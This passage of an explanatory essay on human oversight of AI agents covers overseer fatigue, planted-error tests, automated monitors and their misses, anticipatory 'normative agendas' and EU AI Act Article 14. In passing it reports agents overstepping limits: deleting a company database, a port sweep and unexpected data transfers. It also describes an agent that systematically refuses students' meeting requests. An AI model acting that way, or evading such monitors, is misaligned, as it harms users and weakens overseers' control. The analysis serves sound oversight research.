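Planted errors can also help explain why an overseer is rejecting fewer requests. Suppose an overseer rejects ten of 200 requests in January and two of 200 in June. The agent may have improved, or the overseer may have stopped reading. If the overseer caught 18 of 20 planted errors in January and eight of 20 in June, it becomes much more likely that the overseer stopped reading. Organisations can test agents similarly by asking for something impossible, such as a summary of a deleted file, and seeing whether the agent admits that it can't do it. OpenAI might have learned something useful from such a test before giving its agents hacking tasks they could not solve.

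Measuring how long people take to approve an agent's actions is workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the figures to judge performance. An overseer who knows that fast approvals look bad can also wait 30 seconds and then approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less, so companies that sell agents have a reason to leave these safeguards out.

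### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues summarise their main argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from two problems known from older automation, lost practice and complacency, and add that newcomers may never acquire the skills needed to judge an agent's work.

Developers often train agents using people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a plan that is short, confident and easy to skim. Even if nobody intends it, training on those approvals may lead the next version to produce more plans like that. Such plans are harder to scrutinise, so the next overseer may check even less.

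Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, and it seems plausible, but their evidence that oversight itself causes the decline is weak. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That does not show that supervising agents for a year makes someone worse at catching the agents' mistakes. A direct test would follow two groups of equally skilled people, one supervising agents and the other doing the work by hand, and give both the same flawed runs to examine every few months.

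One of the three objections they answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise during a long and changing task. This is a real difference, and agents also change quickly, so an overseer may not have time to adapt to one before the next arrives. However, the argument also relies on people's own reports of losing concentration, which can't show how common the problem is or whether it lasts.

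Better explanations and logs solve only part of the problem. A tired overseer may not read an explanation carefully, and a wrong explanation can mislead them. Better software also can't make up for a shift that is too long or an overseer's lack of subject knowledge.

The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to watch them. The reply is that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, while existing laws and safety rules require oversight now. Even a very good agent would serve people who want conflicting things. Training on what users prefer won't necessarily help, because users often prefer fluent and agreeable answers that make them less sceptical.

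### What builders and employers can do

Telling people to try harder won't help much if overseeing wears them down. Passi and Singh argue that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to do the job. They warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

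One proposal is that companies that build agents let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. In the fruit-fly case, a biologist could have clicked on the average speed and found that every value came from one fly. The companies would also explain what each control does and when to use it.

The recommendation that builders show users only selected information is harder to judge. A novice might get a short summary and some alerts, while an expert doing risky work would see every tool call. This would spare people from reading thousands of words, but builders choose what to show with familiar failures in mind. The omitted details could include the clue to a new failure, so users also need an easy way to open the full record.

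Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents prepare before anything goes wrong. The contract with the agent's builder should guarantee access to logs and allow an independent review. The organisation should decide what counts as an incident, including a wrong method that happened to give the right answer. It should also name who can stop an agent, cancel its passwords or require it to repeat a run, and give those people time for the work.

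These rules could help with a failure nobody has foreseen. Someone with clear authority to stop a run can do so without first proving what is wrong, and people may later find in a complete log what nobody thought to look for at the time. But people who have the authority to stop a run may not use it. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the port sweep in June 2026 and advised that the run could continue.

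### Software that watches the agent

Software can also do most of the monitoring. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitors that follow an agent as it works, flag anything abnormal, and either stop the agent or alert a person. Monitoring is most useful when mistakes would be serious or hard to undo, or when the agent has a lot of freedom, for example to choose its own tools. A scheduling assistant needs less monitoring than an agent that can transfer money.

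When an automated monitor checks an agent's actions first, people become the second line of defence. The monitor can check every action at any hour, without the approval fatigue that affects human reviewers. Partnership on AI recommends several layers of checks because no single check can catch everything. It also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may send people too many alerts or miss critical failures.

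A fixed rule, such as "no deletion without a backup", catches only the failures it covers. A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour can catch failures that nobody specified. In July 2026, general security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute detected strange data transfers, although staff had not predicted what their agents would do. A language model can also check an agent's trace against a broad question, such as whether the user agreed to an action. Anthropic's classifier does roughly this, but in most of the misses the company examined, it was wrong about whether the user had agreed.

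Some failures involve no unusual action. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a professor's correspondence an hour. It declines some meetings, each for a sensible reason, so no single refusal looks wrong. But students tend to ask at short notice, when the calendar is already full, so over a week the agent turns away far too many of them. The professor, who cares about supervising students, would be dismayed.

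A monitor could find this pattern by comparing refusals across groups, but it would have to check many groups, because overseers wouldn't know in advance that students were the one that mattered. Suppose it checks 100 groupings every week, such as students, journalists and people writing from abroad, and flags any difference that chance alone would produce one week in 100. It would raise about one false alarm a week. One professor could cope with that, but a university with 500 agents monitored this way would get about 500 a week.

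To measure how well a monitor handles unexpected failures, developers could leave out entire types of failure while building it, then count how many of those failures it catches and how many harmless runs it flags. Tests on failures the monitor was built to detect can't measure this.

### Setting aims and limits in advance

Baum and colleagues think people should do most of their oversight work before an agent starts and after it finishes, rather than while watching it run. They call this "anticipatory oversight". If the professor approves every message, there is little point in having an agent. If the professor looks only at overall results, they may discover the neglected students too late. Anticipatory oversight expands the first of the four ways to oversee an agent, setting limits beforehand, into a continuing job.

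The professor would write what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which might look like this:

- **Purposes:** answer routine messages and keep mornings free for writing.
- **Boundaries:** never send anyone an unpublished manuscript.
- **Considerations:** supervising students matters more than talking to journalists.
- **Escalation triggers:** ask before refusing the same person twice.

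The trigger could protect a neglected student even if the professor never imagined that short notice would cause the neglect. The consideration might too, if the agent applies it sensibly. Broad statements like these can cover cases that a list of forbidden actions would miss.

Baum and colleagues explain why this matters by distinguishing immediate reasons from more distant ones. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every pedestrian and junction but still ignore the passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the professor's agent responds correctly to a full calendar but not to the professor's commitment to students. People often haven't put such commitments into words.

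Baum and colleagues therefore don't expect the agenda to be complete. After each period of work, the professor reads what the agent did, notices what the agenda left out, and revises the agenda. This requires that the agenda allow for exceptions, that the professor be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, and that changes take effect quickly. If these conditions can't be met for a high-risk agent, they say, people should wait before using it.

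With this method, overseers learn about some failures only after they have happened once. That may be acceptable when the harm is a week of refused meetings and the professor can apologise. When Crane's agent deleted PocketOS's database, the method would have helped him only if he had already set a boundary that software outside the agent enforced. Escalation triggers can also fail when they depend on the agent noticing that a situation is new, because an agent that mistakes a strange case for a routine one won't ask its overseer.

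Baum and colleagues also consider who should answer for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the agent exposes a colleague's confidential draft in a way no earlier case had suggested. The professor may not deserve blame, but they argue that the professor still owes the colleague an explanation, because the professor could have taken precautions earlier against that general type of harm without predicting the particular event. If the agent didn't follow a sound agenda, the company that built it has to answer as well.

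This could be fairer than leaving the user to take all the blame. It settles who must explain a failure but doesn't explain how anyone would notice it. The proposal is a philosophical argument and doesn't test whether people who write such agendas catch more problems. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that organisations might fill in the documents without controlling anything. They also limit the account to one person in charge and leave out interactions between agents, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

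### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used to select job applicants. An agent that only writes code for a car rental company would probably fall outside this category.

Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, and requires them to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to Baum and colleagues, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override or reverse what it has done, and stop it safely. Mitchell and colleagues add that the Act expects overseers to stay alert to the danger of relying too much on the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

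The Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation should therefore confirm the date for its own type of system.

Article 14(4)(a) contains the most demanding phrase for an overseer, which covers monitoring with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The provider has to make such monitoring possible, but the article does not guarantee that the overseer will succeed. Under Article 14(3), the measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

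Even so, overseers can recognize unexpected performance only if they know what to expect, so they also need a description of a normal run. Baum and colleagues add that an agent's unexpected performance may be a pattern across many actions, as with the refused students, so overseers need a way to see those actions together.

The number of actions an agent takes also limits how much of its work one person can check. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and each needs a minute to check. Checking them all would take six hours and 40 minutes. If the overseer checks a random 20 instead, and a fault affects 80 of the 400, the sample will almost certainly include at least one faulty action. If the fault affects only four, the chance is about 19 per cent. In both cases the overseer still has to recognise the fault.

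A trained person with enough time could meet a duty to look for unexpected performance, and would probably catch common faults that are visible in single actions, but nobody could meet a duty to catch every rare fault. The law will probably help overseers more if regulators ask providers for evidence that people have detected unfamiliar faults in realistic tests, including how many they missed, than if regulators accept a stop button and a named person as proof of effective oversight.

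Baum and colleagues argue that their agenda is compatible with Article 14. However, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties, and it is unclear whether writing a detailed agenda could count as such a modification. If it did, an organisation that spelled out limits for its agent might take on more legal duties than one that kept the default settings.
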